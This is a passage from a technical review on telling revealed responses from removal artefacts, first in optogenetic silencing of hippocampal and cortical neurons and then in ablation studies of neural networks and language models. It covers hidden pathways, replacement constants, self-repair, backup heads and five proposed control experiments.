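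The loss of rivals wasn't the only cause of the increase, either. The light-sensitive protein also got into interneurons, and light suppressed 46 of the 60 recorded. Interneurons and suppressed pyramidal cells responded within 1 to 2 milliseconds, while the neurons whose firing increased took more than 5. This order suggests that the light silenced interneurons directly, and that this released the pyramidal cells from inhibition. In the Oxford experiment, 99.7% of the tagged neurons were pyramidal cells, so direct silencing of interneurons is a much less likely explanation.

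The experiments show that silencing a winner can change it. The suppressed neurons in the rats acquired different fields, and the tagged neurons in the mice lost firing and spatial structure. So restoring a winner after a knock-out may not restore the original competition. *Extrinsic control and intrinsic computation in the hippocampal CA1 circuit* also reports that local silencing rearranged CA1's spatial map, although the circuit could still support place fields.

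### Increases that don't come from losing a direct rival

A neuron can fire more during silencing without having competed with the silenced neurons. In *Optogenetics reveals paradoxical network stabilizations in hippocampal CA1 and CA3*, Watkins de Jong, Mohagheghi Nejad and colleagues (2023) silenced neurons with light in rats, mostly under anaesthesia, and recorded at several distances from the light. In CA3, a region that sends input to CA1, 19 of 41 pyramidal cells recorded 0.2 mm away fired significantly more, as did 6 of 36 at the site of the light. A smaller share of neurons in CA1 also fired more.

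The researchers explain these results with a network in which excitatory neurons excite each other so strongly that only inhibition prevents runaway activity. Such a network can respond in the opposite direction to an intervention. Suppose that $E$ and $I$ are the average rates of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with outside inputs of 10 and $g$:

$$E = 2E - 2I + 10, \qquad I = 2E - I + g$$

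With $g = 4$, the rates settle at $E = 6$ and $I = 8$. If an experimenter partly suppresses the inhibitory neurons by lowering $g$ to 2, the rates settle at $E = 8$ and $I = 9$. The inhibitory neurons fire more despite receiving less outside input, because the released excitatory neurons drive them harder.

Watkins de Jong and colleagues tested this prediction by directing the light-sensitive protein to inhibitory neurons. At low and intermediate light levels, many of these neurons in CA1 did fire more, and at higher levels more of them fell silent. Silencing CA3 also raised the firing of about half the CA1 interneurons in awake rats. The alternative neurons in the Oxford experiment could likewise have fired more because of an effect relayed through several other neurons, so we can't tell from their increase which neurons were their rivals.

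ArchT itself could also cause artefacts. Watkins de Jong and colleagues cite evidence that minutes of continuous light can raise calcium in the outgoing fibres of neurons with ArchT, which may make the fibres signal to other neurons. The untagged control mice in the Oxford experiment had almost no ArchT, so comparison with them can't rule this out. However, the alternative neurons' firing rose and fell with the 30-second pulses, whereas the calcium effect takes minutes to develop and lasts for minutes afterwards.

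### Stimulating quiet neurons instead

Experimenters can also activate a quiet neuron directly and leave its rivals in place. Gauld and colleagues did this in the whisker area of the mouse cortex, where most neurons showed no preference for the whiskers on either side. They aimed light at 30 neurons at a time, of which about 19 typically responded. To detect inhibition, they compared the response to light and whisker movement together with the sum of the responses to each alone:

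$$\Delta = r_{\text{both}} - (r_{\text{light}} + r_{\text{whisker}})$$

$\Delta$ would be zero if the whisker movement had no effect on a neuron's response to light. In units of relative fluorescence, it averaged −0.10 for neurons without a preference, −0.11 for those that preferred the whiskers on the same side as the recorded half of the brain, and 0.004 for those that preferred the opposite side. The neurons with the strongest whisker responses showed almost no reduction, which is evidence against a ceiling on response strength as the cause of the negative values, because a ceiling should have affected those neurons most.

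These differences are good evidence that the inhibition is selective, but stimulation can't reveal what the inhibited neurons detect. Because the light supplies the excitation, even a neuron with no useful input of its own would fire. A test of selectivity requires a quiet neuron's own inputs to determine when it fires. Removing the competing neurons would allow this, but it would also disturb the rest of the circuit.

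Stimulation is better suited to measuring how a quiet neuron's firing affects behaviour. On average, stimulating the small groups did not change which side the mice judged to have received the stronger deflection. But across sessions, the more neurons without a preference the light activated, the more often the mice chose the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain, with a modest correlation of 0.31. The numbers of activated neurons with a preference did not predict the choices.

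Stimulating a losing neuron can also create the selectivity that an experimenter hopes to find. In *Place and behavioral modulation of hippocampal neurons during immobility*, researchers made single CA1 neurons fire while the animal stayed at one location. Eleven of 44 neurons then had a new place field there, compared with 2 of 80 when the animals heard only the sound that had accompanied the stimulation.

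Stimulating many neurons together may affect their place fields less than stimulating one. *Local feedback inhibition tightly controls rapid formation of hippocampal place fields* reports that new fields form reliably when researchers stimulate a single neuron, but that success depends strongly on how many neurons they activate together. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) stimulated CA1 neurons they had tagged during a memory task. Both tagged and untagged neurons changed their firing rates, but their place fields did not change.

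## Telling a revealed response from an artefact of the removal

When the Oxford group silenced active place cells, quieter neurons began to fire at particular locations, but the recordings couldn't show whether those neurons already had a map. The same doubt arises in artificial networks, but experimenters have more ways to resolve it there because the weights stay fixed during the test and they can read, set or freeze any unit.

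### States that no ordinary input produces

A removal leaves the input as it was but can give later layers a combination of active units that no ordinary input produces. Suppose a layer has two blocks whose winners output 1. On some images A wins in one block and D in the other. On all other images C and E win. A unit F in the next layer outputs

$$F = \max(C + D - 1.5,\; 0)$$

| State | C | D | F |
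|---|---|---|---|
| A and D win | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C and E win | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A masked, so C and D win | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

F is inactive on every ordinary image, so training never corrects it, and its response to C and D together is an accident of its weights. Masking A leaves C and D active together, which is an off-distribution state. An experimenter who then saw F become active might conclude that C drives F, which never happens in the intact network.

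Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call units like F hidden pathways. In their example, a small network sorts inputs into two classes. They add the average difference between the classes to two states of one class, and the network then assigns both to the other class. In one of the two cases, the new decision depends entirely on a unit that is silent for every ordinary input of either class, so the change of class does not prove that the added difference carries the class. In an extended version of the network, a further signal can then change the decision to a third class, at a strength that would not do so in an ordinary state. A test that keeps this signal weak would not reveal the problem.

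They also prove that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the outputs of two units, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both ordinary states. Copying the first unit's value from the first state into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. With enough such swaps, this happens for any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every value of one unit can occur with every value of the other. Competing units are unlikely to fill such a box, because one unit's win rules out another's.

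In tests, three common methods of intervening on language models all moved internal states away from those the models normally produce. One of these methods only replaced a layer's activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. An experimenter who masks units in a sparse autoencoder should therefore compare the result with the unmasked reconstruction, because a comparison with the original model would include the autoencoder's own error in the measured effect of the mask.

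Some unfamiliar states are harmless. If later layers use only the sum of two outputs, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change what those layers compute. But Grant and colleagues stress that whether a state is harmful depends on the claim being made. The same change would mislead someone studying what each output contributes.

### Which measurement the removal can distort

An experimenter usually wants to know how a losing unit responds and how its response affects the rest of the network. In a layer that ranks its units once, masking the winning units doesn't change the losing unit's pre-activation, so it can't distort the response.

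The response itself may be an artefact when units inhibit one another, since a loser can then take up the removed winner's feature. It may also be an artefact when the loser competes in a later layer than the one the experimenter edits, because the removal changes the loser's input. F's output of 0.5 is an error of this kind.

Every effective removal changes the input to later layers, so the measured effect on those layers can be wrong for any competitive layer. The AUC of the loser's masked outputs may therefore be sound even if the accompanying change in the network's answer is an artefact. The risk is smaller in networks that were trained with deleted candidates.

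### What to put in the winner's place

When an experimenter removes part of a network, later layers still receive some value in its place, and the choice of value can change the result. Much of the evidence comes from attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences that stop just before a name. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, and John then hands someone a drink. The right answer is "Mary", and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the test sentences. Setting an attention head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on its average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names,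 which removes the information about who gave what to whom and keeps the grammar.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they use the constant that does the least damage. If $M(X)$ is the model's prediction for input $X$, $M(X, a)$ its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the difference between the two predictions, the constant is

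$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(M(X, a),\, M(X)\bigr)$$

They start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent. The table compares the damage from the resulting constant with the damage from other replacements, for the median attention head or other block of GPT-2 small on the task with names.

| Replacement | Damage with the fitted constant, as a share of the damage with this replacement |
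|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Output on a random other input | 17.7% |
| Average output | 33.0% |
| Output on the same sentence with other names | 88.9% |

A component's output can be replaced with zero, its average, its output on a random input or a fitted constant. None of these replacements carries information about the current sentence, so they all delete the same information, and Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond what the fitted constant does to spoofing. For the median component, this extra damage is about 89% of the damage from zeroing. A random replacement can't do less damage on average than the fitted constant either, because its average damage is the average of the damage that different constants do.

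Replacing a component's output with its output on the same sentence with other names keeps some information about the current sentence. It should therefore do less damage than replacing the output with a constant, but for the median component it did slightly more.

The choice matters more when an experimenter removes many parts at once. Li and Janson searched for sets of about 1,000 connections that could do the task with all others replaced. The best set's damage was 32% lower with fitted constants than with matched sentences, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with random inputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find such sets, includes the fitted constant as one of its replacements.

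However, the fitted constant can be a value that the component never outputs. Small damage therefore shows only that the network's predictions changed little, and the network may still be in an unusual state.

These results don't carry over directly to competitive layers, where zero is the ordinary output of a losing unit. In the four-unit block, A outputs 3.1, 3.0, 0 and 0 on the four images, so its average of 1.525 is a value it never produces. The table shows what P and Q in the next block receive on the image with the feature and strong rivals. The experimenter has masked A and B so that C outputs 1.9, but passes a stand-in for A's output to the next block.

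| Stand-in for A | Value at P | Value at Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.57 | 1.9 | Q |
| A's average, 1.525 | 2.10 | 2.21 | Q |
| A's output on the other image with strong rivals, 3.0 | 3.57 | 2.5 | P |

When A's output is replaced with its output from the other image, C's promotion seems to have no effect on the next block's winner. But any replacement other than zero leaves both A and C active, which their block's rule never allows. Zero is therefore the best choice here, although it did the most damage in GPT-2.

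### Take-over in later layers

In the block, masking A promotes B, a rival in the same layer. In language models, parts of later layers can also take over. Wang and colleagues found several "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When they knocked these out, "backup name mover" heads, which normally don't copy the name, began to do so.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of take-over in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a person plays. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and each layer adds to it directly. The researchers recorded every layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top-scoring answer. Then they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on each of 15 other prompts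 and recorded the contributions again.

In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some later layers that had been lowering the preferred answer's logit now lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing parts, the cause Wang and colleagues had suspected, can't explain the repair.

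Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in several families of models, on text of the kind the models had trained on. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

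Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the removal. So an experimenter can't correct for self-repair by adding a fixed percentage to every measured effect.

Some of this repair involves no take-over at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides its list of activity by a factor $S$ that grows with the length of the list. Removing a head usually shortens the list, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. If no later part responds, the logit changes by

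$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the rescaling alone makes up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers. For one head that showed the effect well, the factor fell on every token they examined when they replaced the head's output with zero, and on about 91% when they replaced it with the head's output on other text.

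Reduced opposition can also look like a take-over. Suppose one part adds 1 to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no silent part has become active. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way in the last layer of a small model. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for 10% or more of the contribution of the head they removed.

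*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such opposition is common even without any removal. In five of seven model families, what a layer added to the model's activity partly reversed what the layer before it had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two. Scaling one layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size changed the next layer's opposition roughly in proportion.

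When a layer's contribution was removed entirely, the next layer sometimes added activity in the same direction as the missing contribution, most strongly in early layers. If the next layer had only stopped opposing the contribution, it would have been neutral. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal creates a state that doesn't occur in training, and that the compensation may have an unrelated cause. They also found no systematic reversal between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, so such reversal is unlikely to explain the backup name movers.

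The backup name movers look more like genuine losing units. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, with nothing removed. They also begin copying names when they receive the activity that the regular name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue and that the regular name movers, which come earlier, usually act on it first, although it doesn't show how they keep the backup heads from acting.

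### A backup that acts only when the first cause is gone

A backup can make the usual test of importance fail completely. McGrath and colleagues describe a simple case in which a signal $u$ sets a component $x$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad f(x, u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The backup $f$ is silent as long as $x$ works. With $u = 3$, the possible runs are:

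| Run | $x$ | Backup | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $x$ removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Backup removed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either part alone leaves the output at 3, so an experimenter who tested the parts one by one would conclude that neither matters, even though $x$ produced the whole output in the intact run. An experimenter could also make the opposite mistake and credit the backup with that output, because the backup produces the whole output once $x$ is gone. McGrath and colleagues suggest approaching such questions with theories of actual causality, which are used to determine what caused an outcome on a particular occasion.

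The backup's output of 3 is still a latent response, because the backup would give it if $x$ were absent. To test whether this output reflects the backup's own selectivity, the experimenter can keep $x$ at zero and vary $u$. This backup's output follows $u$, so it carries information about the signal. If a backup gave 3 whenever $x$ was missing, regardless of $u$, it would only be reacting to the removal.

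### Holding other units at their original values

An experimenter can measure what $x$ contributed in the intact run by removing it while holding the backup at its original value of 0. The output then falls from 3 to 0. McGrath and colleagues define a component's direct effect this way, holding every other component at the value it had before the removal.

The same procedure prevents take-over in a competitive layer. In the four-unit block, removing A and holding B and D at their original output of 0 lets C output 1.9, the same result as masking every rival. In a network with lateral inhibition, the procedure can distinguish a blocked response from a missing one. In the example with three overlapping units, removing unit 1 makes unit 3 active, and unit 3 keeps unit 2 silent. With unit 3 held at 0, unit 2 outputs 0.3 on feature 1. This shows that unit 3 was blocking unit 2, but the output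 is still the false response to another unit's feature.

With $x$ and the backup both at 0 while $u$ is 3, the network is in a state that neither an ordinary run nor the simple removal of $x$ produces. Li and Janson warn that such contradictions between a replaced part and the rest of the network can make later activity incoherent. The experimenter gets a clearer answer about one component but has to rely on the later layers' response to an even less familiar state.

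Wang and colleagues use a form of partial removal called path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits, and leaves its other effects unchanged. Rushing and Nanda recommend using this method, freezing the factor $S$, and not replacing head outputs with zero. Freezing $S$ prevents the false repair, but $S$ then no longer matches the length of the activity it divides.

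### Five controls

These remedies reduce artefacts but do not show whether any remain. Five controls can help detect those that do. No published study seems to have used all five together, but each follows from the ways a removal can mislead.

The experimenter can start by removing rivals one at a time, strongest first, and plotting the loser's output after each step. In a layer that ranks its units once, the plot should show a single jump, as it would for C in the four-unit block. If the loser's output stays at zero while another unit becomes active, that unit has taken over and the experimenter has to keep removing rivals. If the output keeps changing after the original loser has won, the removals also affect its input, or the units inhibit one another.

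However, the shape of the plot can't identify a false response. In the example with three overlapping units, the experimenter removes units 1 and 3, and unit 2's output on feature 1 stays at 0 after the first removal and rises to 0.3 after the second. A selective unit would give the same kind of step.

The next check is to find inputs on which the rivals are naturally weak, so that the loser can win without any removal. C outputs 2.0 on such an image with its feature, close to the 1.9 that masking reveals, which supports reading the 1.9 as a real response. Unit 2 fails this test because it outputs 0.4 on an input of feature 1 plus 0.1 of feature 2 once its rivals are removed, but nothing on 0.1 of feature 2 alone. This control is not available if the rivals always respond more strongly to the same feature, and inputs with weak rivals may also differ in other ways.

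The third control is a sham removal, in which the experimenter removes the same number of randomly chosen losers. These already output zero, so in most artificial networks nothing should change. If the unit under study responds anyway, the procedure is at fault, perhaps because the mask changes more than the ranking. In a brain, the experimenter would silence randomly chosen quiet neurons to test for side effects of the light. This sham has to use animals that have not yet undergone the real silencing, because repeated silencing changes the circuit.

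A sham removal of losing units can't show how the network reacts to the loss of an active unit. To test that, the experimenter should also remove winners that have similar outputs but don't compete with the unit under study. If the unit responds just as much after this removal, it is probably reacting to the disturbance. The random sets of experts in Salomone and colleagues' study served a similar purpose.

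The fourth control repeats the real removal on matched inputs that differ only in the loser's feature. Such inputs can be built like the sentences of Wang and colleagues, which keep the structure and exchange the names. With A and B masked, C outputs 1.9 with its feature and 0.1 without it. A unit that responds only to the winner's feature, or to the disturbance, gives the same output on both inputs. If a unit also responds to its own feature, the difference between the two outputs shows how much depends on that feature. For example, in a network with only units 1 and 2, removing unit 1 makes unit 2 output 0.8 on feature 1 plus 0.5 of feature 2, and 0.3 on feature 1 alone, so 0.5 of the larger output depends on feature 2.

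The final test is to edit the winner's feature out of the input and leave all the units in place. The winner then loses its advantage without any intervention inside the network. The revealed response disappears if it came from the winner's feature. Without feature 1, unit 2 outputs 0.2 when the input contains 0.5 of feature 2. This is less than the difference of 0.5 between the matched inputs because the penalty of 0.3 now falls entirely on feature 2.

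Editing the image can also reveal responses that masking the winning unit can't. In a sparse autoencoder, for example, the absorbed animal unit's own weights keep it inactive when a dog is present, so masking another unit doesn't activate it. But if the winning and losing units' features share part of the image, removing one feature damages the other. A careless edit can also produce an input unlike any in training, so the response may again be an artefact of the removal.

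| Control | The unit's own selectivity | Another loser has taken over | Response to the winner's feature | Reaction to the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals removed one by one | One jump, then flat in a ranked layer | Zero until that loser is removed too | Can look the same as selectivity | Can change with each removal |
| Inputs with weak rivals | Similar response, nothing removed | Responds here if it is selective | Weak or no response | No response |
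| Random losers removed | No change | No change | No change | Responds if the procedure is the cause |
| Matched inputs | Higher with the feature | Zero on both | Same on both | Same on both |
| Winner's feature edited out | Response remains | May still lose to the other unit | Response disappears | Response disappears |

These controls mainly test the loser's response. To check its effect on later layers, Grant and colleagues suggest recording which later units become active after an intervention but never on ordinary inputs. This check would flag F in the example with two blocks.

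They also suggest moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of ordinary states. In their two-class example, this removes the false decision. But a mixture of ordinary states is not always an ordinary state. The resulting mixture lies halfway between two ordinary states of the target class, and the network doesn't assign it to that class either.

Another approach is to train the intervention to stay close to ordinary states. Grant and colleagues did this in a language model and reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. In a small synthetic network, a measure of the distance between altered and ordinary states fell from 0.032 to 0.007. They warn that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

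### Selectivity and use

A unit can pass all five controls and still have little effect on what the network does, because selectivity describes how the unit responds to inputs and not how later layers use its output. Studies that deleted selective units from image classifiers showed how much a unit's selectivity can differ from its use to the network.

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, deleted units one at a time from two networks trained to recognise 1,000 categories of object. Deleting less selective units generally did more harm, although the researchers had expected selective units to matter. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from deleting it was −0.43 in one layer of AlexNet but only −0.09 in the next.

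Deleting some selective units slightly improved average performance. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 of these units and found that deleting one made the network slightly worse at that unit's own category and slightly better at the others. The network was therefore using these units, but averaging over all categories hid their effect. When the researchers deleted many units together, the networks that kept a mixture of selective and less selective units performed best.

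Kanda and colleagues deleted each unit by setting its output to zero, which may explain part of the negative correlation. Zero is close to the usual output of a highly selective unit, which is silent on most images. But a less selective unit is active on many images, so zeroing it also removes an average signal that later layers may rely on. Replacing each unit's output with its average would show how much of the correlation remains, but they didn't try this.

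Other deletion studies disagreed about whether selectivity matters. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews several. In one, deleting single units suggested that selectivity was unimportant, but deleting more and more units together suggested that it helped. Leavitt and Morcos argue that other units may duplicate what a deleted unit does. Deletion also tests a network that trained with the unit present, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place.

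They therefore changed the training. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average response to the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average response to the other classes. They then added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising it raised one network's accuracy by over 2%. In another, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network less accurate.

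The result is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need units selective for single classes, but weaker evidence about units selective for simpler features. A unit that responds only to vertical strokes could help recognise many classes and would score low on this measure. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which deleting units with a strong preference for one edge orientation did more harm than deleting units with a weak preference.

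The later work on self-repair is another reason for caution about the deletion studies, at least in language models. If later layers compensate for a deleted part, performance can drop only slightly even when the intact model relies heavily on that part. Li and Janson's results point to the opposite error, since a poorly chosen replacement can make a part seem far more important than it is.

In a layer where losing units output zero, a unit contributes nothing on inputs where it loses, however selective its latent response. The effect of promoting it shows what the network could do with its signal. To find out whether the network actually uses the unit, an experimenter has to remove it on inputs where it wins.
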